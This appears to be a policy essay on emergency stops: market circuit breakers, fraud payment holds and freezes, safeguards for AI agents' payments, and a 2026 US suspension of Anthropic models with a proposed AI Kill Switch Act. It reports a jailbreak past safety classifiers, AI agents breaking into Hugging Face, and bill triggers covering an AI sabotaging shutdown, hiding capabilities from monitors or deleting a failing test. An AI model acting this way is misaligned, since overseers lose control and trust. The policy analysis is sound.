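A limit that suits one period can be badly wrong for another. The original American circuit breaker of 1988 was set to halt trading if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. Regulators raised the limit to 350 points, but when the breaker first halted trading, in October 1997, 350 points was again only about 4.5%. The industry thought the halt was unjustified, and the exchanges switched to percentage limits.

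Percentage thresholds can also go out of date, as South Korea found in 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes the Korean rules. If the main index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8% down for over a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes and then resumes with a ten-minute auction. Trading halts again if the fall reaches 15%, and the market closes for the day at 20%.

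The KOSPI circuit breaker halted trading on 28 July and again the next day. The Korea Times counted the second halt as the eighth (*Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes another halt on 15 October, which also stopped trading on the smaller KOSDAQ market.

*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) examines funds that magnify the daily moves of two companies making up about half of the Korean market. It reports that the KOSPI's annualised volatility rose from 19.5% to 86.1% between the periods it compares, though not necessarily because of the funds alone. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives the size of a typical daily move:

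- before: 19.5% ÷ √252 ≈ 1.2%, so an 8% fall is about 6.5 times a typical move
- after: 86.1% ÷ √252 ≈ 5.4%, so an 8% fall is about 1.5 times a typical move

An emergency measure can thus become fairly routine without any change in the rule. Raising the limit whenever volatility rises would reduce the number of halts but weaken the protection when losses are largest. A limit set in proportion to normal activity needs regular review by someone who can judge whether the new normal level is acceptable.

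### The halts of 24 August 2015

Pausing one share can also distort the price of another. On 24 August 2015, as markets fell sharply at the opening, price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, according to SEC staff. Most of the pauses involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

Such a fund normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had not opened or had paused. Traders could not reliably calculate what a fund was worth or trade its holdings to protect themselves, so many did not trade. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26% at its lowest point, while the index never fell much more than 5%.

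Price bands can then hinder the recovery, because they also limit rises. A fund that has fallen much too far may hit its upper limit as it recovers and pause again. This seems to have happened in March 2020, when the exchanges recorded more pauses from rising prices than from falling ones after most of the market-wide halts. On 16 March there were about 816 pauses in single shares, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*.

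The exchanges have changed some of the rules since 2015. For example, if a share opens without a trade, its first band now depends on the previous day's price rather than the opening quotes, which can be far from any sensible value. But the basic problem remains whenever one product's price depends on another product's and that other product has stopped trading.

A market-wide halt avoids this by stopping linked products together, but the coordination isn't perfect. In March 2020 some futures kept trading for a minute after a halt began, and the options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades. The SEC now requires exchanges to take part in industry-wide tests of the breaker and to report on any halt within six months.

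### What AI agents on the open internet lack

AI agents that trade on an exchange are subject to the same controls as other trading software. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested additional controls in a simulated market of agents built on language models. One was a rule outside the model that halted trading after unusually large price moves. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the rule caused 0.6 false halts per calm hour when its threshold was three standard deviations and 0.2 when it was five. With Gemini agents, which moved prices more, the rates were 2.4 and 1.5. A threshold that suits one model may therefore cause far too many false halts with another.

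The simulations also show that the safe state for a trading agent that reaches its loss limit is to stop trading rather than sell everything it holds, because many agents selling at once would deepen the fall.

Outside an exchange, most of the conditions that make these automatic halts workable are missing for AI agents. Everyone in a market can see the same price, so an exchange can write a rule that refers to it. No comparable number would show that agents are stealing passwords from one company and storing them with another. Each company sees its own logs, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July.

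Exchanges also have a recognised authority for each halt. When the exchange that lists a share pauses trading in it, the other exchanges must pause too. In May 2010, before this was required, orders moved to wherever trading was still possible. An AI agent that loses its account with one online service can likewise try another, and nobody has the power to stop it everywhere.

Voluntary cooperation may not fill that gap. In one of the simulations, agents ignored news until a second source confirmed it, which kept a fake headline from crashing the market. When this check failed for a random quarter of the 800 agents, the headline still caused a crash in at least 80% of the runs. A safeguard that most operators adopt could fail in the same way if the remaining agents are numerous enough to do the damage themselves.

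An exchange can also collect orders during a halt and hold a reopening auction that restarts everyone at one price, and it can cancel trades that should not have happened. By contrast, after a halt that affects several companies' AI agents, nobody has a set procedure for deciding which unfinished tasks may continue, in what order, or who reverses the completed ones.

The broker's check on each order is the easiest part to copy, because a bank or a website can check an agent's requests without needing a shared signal or authority over anyone else.

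## Holding, recalling and freezing payments

Banks already check the payments their customers send, but they have only seconds to check an instant payment. Suppose a fraudster emails a fake invoice to a company, and the company's AI agent pays it by instant transfer. The fraudster moves the money to another account, then withdraws it as cash or converts it to cryptocurrency. The table lists who can still intervene at each stage.

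| Stage | Who can act | What they can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the payee's details | Company's bank | Warn that the name doesn't match the account | Until the agent authorises the payment |
| Agent authorises the payment | Company's bank | Refuse it if it exceeds a limit the company has set | Until the payment leaves |
| Bank processes the order | Company's bank | Reject it or, in the UK, hold it | Ten seconds in the EU, up to four business days in the UK |
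| Money reaches the fraudster's account | Fraudster's bank | Freeze it and agree to a recall | Until the fraudster moves it, perhaps minutes |
| Money moves to another account | The next bank | Freeze it, once someone has traced it there | Until the next transfer |
| Fraudster buys stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency | The tokens' issuer | Freeze the wallet that holds them | Until the fraudster swaps them for something else |
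| Fraudster withdraws cash or buys bitcoin | Police, or an exchange if the bitcoin arrives there | Seize or freeze what they can find | No fixed limit, but the chances are poor |

The company's bank can stop a payment on its own before the money leaves. After that, it needs help from whichever institution holds the money. It can ask the receiving bank to return the payment, which is called a recall, but this achieves little if the receiving account is already empty. Freezing the money is therefore usually more urgent than getting it back.

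### Ten seconds in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires money sent by instant transfer to be available in the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept such payments since 9 January 2025 and to offer them since 9 October 2025. Banks in the other EU countries follow in 2027. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation within ten seconds, it must immediately restore the payer's account.

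A program can score a payment for fraud within ten seconds, but an employee cannot phone the customer in that time. In practice, a bank that still has doubts must either let the payment through or reject it.

Banks used to screen each transfer for sanctions by comparing the payer and payee with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. This flagged a very large number of transfers, most of them harmless. Staff couldn't examine a flagged instant payment in time, so banks rejected it. The regulation now requires banks to stop screening instant payments this way and instead check their own customers against the lists at least once a day, and immediately after a new freeze takes effect.

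This moves the check to a time when nobody is in a hurry, which works for sanctions because the lists change only occasionally. It would work less well for fraud because a fraudster's account can look ordinary until the first victim pays into it.

The payer's bank also checks the payee's name outside the ten seconds. It must compare the name with the account number before the payer can authorise the transfer, and warn the payer if they don't match. The payer may ignore the warning, and so might an agent instructed to get the invoice paid. A company can prevent this by programming its payment system to block the transfer when there is a mismatch. Companies that send payments in batches can opt out of the name check, which seems unwise if an agent prepares the batches.

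A company can also arrange more time. The regulation lets a payer and its bank agree to send a payment at a set time, and the ten seconds start only then. So an agent's payments could wait 15 minutes, as in the earlier example, as long as the bank also agrees to cancel waiting payments on request.

### Up to four business days in the UK

British law gives banks more time when they suspect fraud. Normally the money must arrive by the end of the business day after the payer's bank receives the order, and most transfers arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, a bank may hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the two conditions, both of which the bank must meet. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms.)

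- The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It establishes those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order.

If an order arrives on a Thursday morning, the bank has until the end of Friday to establish its grounds and can then hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday. The power covers only sterling payments within the UK that the payer starts, so it excludes card payments started by a shop.

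The bank may use the time only to contact the payer, the police or others who can help it decide, and it must send the payment as soon as it is satisfied. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the payer of taking part in the fraud or the law forbids telling them. It also owes the payer any interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not the profit from a missed investment.

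In Schwartau's terms, the EU deadline shortens protection time to a few seconds plus however long the fraudster takes to move the money. The British power lengthens it by days, but only if the bank becomes suspicious before it sends the payment, so it doesn't help a victim who notices the fraud after the money has gone.

The power also has gaps when AI agents make payments. A bank can use it to hold a payment if someone tricked the agent with a fake invoice, but not if the agent malfunctions and pays a genuine supplier 72 times, because nobody has been dishonest. Larger companies can agree with their bank that the power won't apply to them. A bank that asks the payer to confirm a suspicious payment also learns little if the agent that made the mistake answers the message, so the company should give its bank a person's phone number.

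Some firms that responded to the FCA's consultation worried about delaying legitimate payments. A shop that receives no money may assume the customer has cancelled, keep the goods, and then receive the payment days later. Others pointed out that a victim who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank if the first one refuses. The FCA expects banks to record the length of each delay, the grounds for it, and whether they eventually sent the payment. Those records would make it possible to estimate how often a bank holds a harmless payment.

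### Recalling money through the FBI

Once a payment has left, the victim's bank has to find someone at the receiving bank who will act on its request. In the United States, the FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain provides that contact. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* describe the route:

1. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and to provide a letter protecting the receiving bank from liability.
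2. The victim files a complaint with the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's website for reporting online crime.
3. IC3's Recovery Asset Team checks whether the complaint is complete and meets its criteria.
4. If the money went to an American account, the team sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.
5. If the money went abroad, the team alerts the FBI's office for that country and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. FinCEN then contacts its foreign counterpart.

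FinCEN can't give orders to a foreign bank, so it shares what it knows with the foreign authority and encourages it to use its own legal powers. According to FinCEN (2026), this is most likely to succeed if the victim reports the transfer within 72 hours, but that period is not a cut-off. ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), written for American title insurers, had listed 72 hours as a strict requirement for international cases, along with a minimum of $50,000 and a recall notice already sent through the SWIFT banking network.

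The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 3,900 Kill Chain cases in 2025. The table separates them by destination, and the international loss is the total minus the domestic figure.

| Kill Chain cases, 2025 | Number | Reported loss | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

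The gap between domestic and foreign cases is smaller than one might expect, given how many more people have to act when the money has gone abroad. But these cases are only a selection of those reported to IC3, which in 2025 received more than 80,000 complaints about fake technical support and people posing as officials alone. The Kill Chain's 58% therefore isn't a reliable estimate of a typical victim's chance of getting help.

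Money can also be frozen without being returned. In its review of the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN (2026) reports that victims and law enforcement referred $362.6 million in foreign transfers. Partners abroad froze $182.2 million of this, about half, and returned $95.5 million, about a quarter, to victims within the year. Some of the rest may be returned later.

Having the right contact can matter as much as speed. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their attorneys. They told their bank, and the real attorneys tried several times to reach the receiving bank but couldn't. After the buyers complained to IC3, its Recovery Asset Team asked the receiving bank to freeze the money, and the bank replied that the full amount was still there and on hold.

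One freeze can also stop later frauds. In March 2025, the team had an account frozen after a home buyer in Missouri sent it $1.3 million. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

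The Kill Chain can follow money to a "second hop" (the next account) if the complaint includes those details. Speed and volume make this harder. Criminals who take over an account may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks. Each bank then has to act separately, and one slow reply leaves part of the money unfrozen. An AI agent could split a theft in the same way at almost no cost. INTERPOL (2026) warns that agents can already plan and run complete fraud campaigns.

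A company whose own agent sent the payment has an advantage, because its payment log should contain the details FinCEN needs: the payee's name, account, bank and country, and the payment's date, currency and amount. A program could fill in the complaint within seconds of the company discovering the fraud, and a person could then check and send it.

### Stopping payments across borders

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs a similar channel called I-GRIP (Global Rapid Intervention of Payments). The victim reports to the local police, who send a request through INTERPOL's network of 196 countries. Police in the receiving country then work with its banks and financial intelligence unit to block the money.

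INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024) gives the dates of its best-known case. On 19 July 2024, a commodity firm in Singapore sent $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste after an email from a fake supplier. It discovered the fraud on 23 July, when the real supplier said it hadn't been paid. The firm went to the police, who contacted INTERPOL the same day. Confirmation that Timor-Leste had withheld $39 million arrived on 24 or 25 July. (INTERPOL's account gives both dates.)

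Detecting the fraud took four days, and the steps that followed took one or two. The firm reported it after the 72-hour window FinCEN recommends, yet still saved 92% of the money. The fraudsters had been slow to move the money, which a victim can't count on, but the case shows that a late report is still worth making.

INTERPOL has reported other successes. Its *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation* says that Korean and Emirati police used I-GRIP to intercept $3.91 million that a steel company had sent to Dubai, and that the company got all of it back. In 2026, Singapore and Oman blocked a transfer of $6.6 million. It's hard to calculate a success rate from such examples. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) reports that police in 97 countries and territories intercepted $293 million and blocked 31,014 bank accounts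 between January and April, but these totals include raids and ordinary account freezes as well as I-GRIP.

I-GRIP and the Kill Chain can be quick because they involve only a request to keep the money where it is. A court that wants bank records from abroad as evidence usually needs a formal legal request, which takes far longer.

In Singapore's well-organised national scheme, bank employees work in the same office as the police at the Anti-Scam Centre, so an officer can request a freeze by speaking to a colleague. The Singapore Police Force reported scam losses of about S$1.1 billion in 2024, of which the centre recovered about S$182 million, roughly a sixth. This share is much lower than the Kill Chain's 58%, but it is measured against all reported scam losses, including those that victims noticed months later. It is therefore probably the more realistic guide to what rapid freezing achieves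 overall.

Since July 2025, Singapore's police have also been able to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, initially for up to 30 days. They can send the restriction order to several banks at once, which helps with victims who won't listen to their bank.

### How issuers freeze stablecoins

A thief who buys cryptocurrency with stolen money puts it out of the banks' reach, but if the thief buys a stablecoin, its issuer may still be able to freeze the funds. Most large stablecoins have an issuer that promises to redeem each token for a dollar. The program that records who owns the tokens includes a blacklist. When the issuer adds a wallet's address to the list, the program rejects any attempt to send tokens from that wallet. The issuer doesn't need the thief's password or the help of the exchange where the thief bought the tokens.

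A stablecoin freeze takes effect within seconds or minutes of the issuer's final approval, but the approval can be slow. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, requires several people to approve a freeze. One of them submits the request to the blockchain, the public record of transactions, and the others confirm it. Anyone watching the blockchain can see the request before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot, which sells tools for tracing stolen tokens, reported in May 2025 that in one case 44 minutes had passed between request and freeze, and that wallet owners had moved about $78 million during such gaps since 2017. AMLBot has a commercial interest in the problem, but the blockchain records when each request and freeze occurred.

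A simple program could watch for these requests and empty a wallet as soon as its address appears. Tether could largely close the gap by collecting the signatures privately and submitting them together. This would be just as safe, since the same people would still have to agree.

### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows how much difference token issuers can make by freezing stolen funds. Thieves, whom two tracing firms identified as a North Korean hacking unit, emptied the exchange's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing the tracing firm TRM Labs, reports that they took most of the money in about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after this main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later.

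TRM's Ari Redbord later said that Tether and Circle froze $2.4 billion in roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). Binance's count the next day was about $3 billion and included freezes by all its partners, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026) gives the latest total.

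| Time | Frozen or intercepted | Share of $6.34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes after the main sweep | $1.8 billion | 28% |
| About an hour after the theft | $2.4 billion | 38% |
| 30 October, 19:33 UTC | $3 billion | 47% |
| 3 November | $2.85 billion | 45% |

Most of the freezing happened in the first hour, and almost none after the first day. That pattern is clear enough even though the figures aren't fully consistent. The small drop at the end may reflect falling token prices or a corrected count.

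The theft was largely over before Tether acted, but the freezes still worked because the thieves hadn't yet exchanged all their stablecoins. For those tokens, the harm became irreversible only when a thief swapped them, and even a program needs time to find enough buyers for nearly two billion dollars' worth.

The thieves also held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which have no issuer to freeze them. Investigators can follow these coins on the blockchain but have to wait for the coins to reach an exchange that will cooperate. Three and a half weeks later, $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that mix many people's coins to hide where they came from. Binance hadn't confirmed how much of the frozen money it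 had recovered.

A company that lets an agent handle cryptocurrency should consider which currency the agent holds. If USDC is stolen, a phone call to the issuer might save some of the money. Bitcoin has no issuer to call, so the company has to rely almost entirely on limits and holds that apply before the transfer.

### Freezing the wrong accounts

The account the FBI froze in the Missouri case belonged to another victim. Its owner had fallen for an overpayment scam, in which a fraudster sends someone too much money and asks for the difference back. The owner had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, so the freeze was still right because it kept the money from leaving. But stolen money often passes through the accounts of people who don't know where it came from, and investigators find more of these people the further they trace it.

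Thailand had this problem on a large scale in 2025. Under an emergency decree from 2023, a Thai bank can hold money as soon as a customer reports a fraud, and can alert the other banks the money has passed through. The victim then has 72 hours to go to the police, who have seven days to decide whether to extend the hold. The aim is to catch mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money.

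In September 2025, many small traders found that they couldn't use their accounts because a customer had paid them with money that investigators later traced to a fraud. A figure of three million frozen accounts circulated in the press, but it doesn't show how many belonged to innocent people. The freezes also affected wider trade, because other traders stopped accepting bank transfers and asked for cash.

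The Bank of Thailand and the police responded by telling banks to hold only the disputed sum where possible. If an innocent trader with 80,000 baht receives 500 baht of stolen money, freezing the account blocks all 80,500 baht, including the money for rent and stock, whereas holding the disputed sum blocks only 500 baht. Account holders could also ask their bank or the national anti-scam hotline to review a freeze.

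Holding only the disputed sum does less to stop a real mule than freezing the whole account, because the mule can keep receiving money from other victims. A bank could reasonably start with that hold and freeze the account after a second report, or if the account passes on nearly everything it receives within minutes. The account holder needs a quick way to object to either a hold or a freeze. An automatic freeze that takes seconds to impose but weeks to lift will turn honest customers against the system, as the Thai traders' return to cash suggests.

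### Limits and proof of consent for agents

Payment companies have started designing controls specifically for AI agents. In September 2025, Google and more than 60 partners published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common format for recording what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The record, called a mandate, carries a digital signature so nobody can alter it without being detected.

If the user is present, they sign a mandate for the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as buying two concert tickets for at most $200 before Friday. A separate record shows the bank or card network that an agent is involved and whether the user was present to approve the purchase.

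The mandate lets a bank that notices a strange payment see that an agent made it and on whose authority, without first searching for the operator. It also helps to settle who is liable afterwards. But it can't show that the agent chose well, since an agent can buy tickets from a fake website while keeping to every condition its user signed.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. Under this protocol, the agent passes the seller a token instead of the customer's card number, which the agent never sees. The token works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The payment company issues the token and also processes the payment, so it can refuse a revoked token immediately. A mandate that several companies rely on is harder to withdraw, because each company has to learn that the user has revoked it.

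A company's daily spending limit can stop a series of wrong payments that a per-payment limit would allow. Under the EU's instant payments law, customers can ask their bank to cap instant transfers either per payment or per day. If an agent wrongly paid out €2,000 every ten seconds, a cap of €2,000 per payment would never stop it, but a cap of €20,000 per day would stop it after ten payments, or 100 seconds, even if no one had noticed the error.

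The same law requires banks to let customers change their limit at any time before they place a payment order. This helps a person with an unusually large bill, but an agent with full rights to the company's bank account could raise its own limit. The company should give the agent access only to make payments and reserve limit changes for an employee with separate credentials.

Limits and expiry dates are even more important when agents pay in stablecoins. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets an agent pay for data or a service as part of an ordinary web request. Each authorisation is for a fixed amount and expires, but once a payment is complete, there is no bank-style recall procedure and no card company to complain to. The stablecoin's issuer could freeze the recipient's wallet, but is unlikely to do so over a few cents. An agent that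 makes a million such payments by mistake could lose its owner a substantial sum, even if no single payment is worth the effort of recovering.

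## Government emergency orders to suspend an AI system

A government can try to shut down an AI model with an emergency order, a binding instruction that takes effect before the usual hearing or review. Banks and token issuers can block an AI agent's payments, but they can't switch off the model behind it. The United States first issued such an order for a widely used AI model in June 2026, leading Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. The company took them offline within hours and needed almost three weeks to fully restore them.

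### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking, and divert them to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past these safeguards.

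| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thu 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| Thu evening to Fri morning | At least five other companies also call officials |
| Fri 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to decide on a response |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| About 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
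| 5:21 p.m. | A letter imposing export controls arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |
| Tue 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| Fri 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for a list of organisations |
| Tue 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| Wed 1 July | Fable 5 is available again worldwide |

The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 p.m. on Friday, but the letter did not arrive until nearly three hours later. Officials spent at least part of the afternoon on the phone with Amodei. These times come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Cai and Haslett's Politico report *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

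The Commerce Department, which administers US export controls, sent the letter. It was an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The requirement also applied inside the United States, because US rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export.

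The order covered only foreigners, so Americans could still legally use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off access for everyone worldwide.

An "is informed" letter can be issued quickly because few people have to agree to it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to. It adds that an ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

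### Where the accounts differ

The origin of the warning is disputed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the jailbreak almost by accident, on a call scheduled for another subject. Cai and Haslett's source says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called, and said the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risk.

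Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act and turned to export controls as a last resort. A source close to the company says the 90-minute demand came with no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. The accounts may be compatible. Amodei was on the phone by about 1:15 p.m., and officials could have felt they were being patient during the four hours of argument before the letter arrived, while the company still felt caught off guard.

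The sharper disagreement is about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem. Amodei did argue that the bypass was narrow and didn't justify a recall, and Anthropic didn't withdraw the models within the 90 minutes.

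The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it. Officials say the company ignored the spirit of an executive order from earlier that month, which set up voluntary sharing of new models with the government. Some weeks before, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls because a foreign telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China had access to Mythos. Anthropic had cut that company off.

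Accounts differ on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Officials told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that they had "proof", but they have not published it. Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an actual exploit.

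Anthropic chose these tests and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. Unless officials have stronger unreleased evidence, the suspension looks like a false halt. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agrees that there was no real jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down.

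### Hours to stop, weeks to resume

Access ended about nine hours after the 1 p.m. demand and about four and a half hours after the letter. Fable 5 was back by midday on 1 July, about 18 and a half days after access ended, so resuming took about 50 times as long as stopping.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because officials can stop a model on suspicion alone, but restarting it requires fixing the problem and testing the fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

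But nobody had set the conditions for a restart. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department to ask which criteria it would use to restore access, who would decide, and what evidence was behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were then insisting on safeguards that no one could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible for any current model.

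The first relaxation, on 26 June, covered only Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* lists the beneficiaries as named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name the people who would use it.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic has promised the government early access to future models that are especially capable in areas relevant to national security, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for official tests. These promises cover much more than the flaw that prompted the order. In its account, Anthropic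 does not say when the classifier was finished, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to engineering and how much to bargaining.

### The legal basis of the June order

Officials issued the order quickly partly because they used an existing power, but that power was a poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also relied on a provision for interim controls on emerging technology.

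The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The department's lawyers could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The rules on ordinary software weaken this argument. They exempt the machine-readable version of a program from the rule that treats sharing code with foreigners inside the country as an export, even though a skilled programmer can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

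Anthropic complied without waiting for a court ruling. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. An 18-day halt can easily end before a judge rules on it, so a weak legal basis may do little to prevent another.

The June letter may also have made formal orders less necessary. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest and without a binding order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's release if they don't follow the voluntary procedure.

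### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a power specifically to suspend AI systems in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who also signed the letter to the Commerce Department, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The details here come from a 13 July draft that Lieu posted on the House website.

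The bill covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, a company offers it to others, and that company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and then every year.

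Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the department must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

The department could issue an emergency order once it determines, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that one of these incidents has occurred outside structured testing:

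- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

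The thresholds are very uneven. An order issued after a system has killed ten people can only prevent further harm. Read literally, the last trigger would include even a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work, so the department would have to decide which of many small misbehaviours deserve an emergency order.

Neither of the summer's two best-known cases clearly falls under the Act. In June, as far as is publicly known, the jailbreak came from researchers testing the model, and the model did what its user asked. That was probably not a covered incident, so the Act would not have authorised the order against Anthropic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July clearly pursued goals nobody had intended, but they did so during a test, and many ran on research models that OpenAI was not selling. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the controlled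 environment and that the testing exemption no longer applied, but it would still be doubtful whether the Act covers an unreleased model at all.

Under the bill, an order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". The department would then check the confirmation, for instance by inspecting the site. The bill doesn't set a deadline in hours for the shutdown itself, so the order would have to set one.

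Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This deadline has the same weakness as California's, because the 15 days never start if nobody notices the incident.

A company that disobeys an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day. Both penalties require notice and a chance to be heard. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher penalty is nearly 15 times daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same penalty is about 15% of daily revenue, so paying it might cost less than stopping. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the law.

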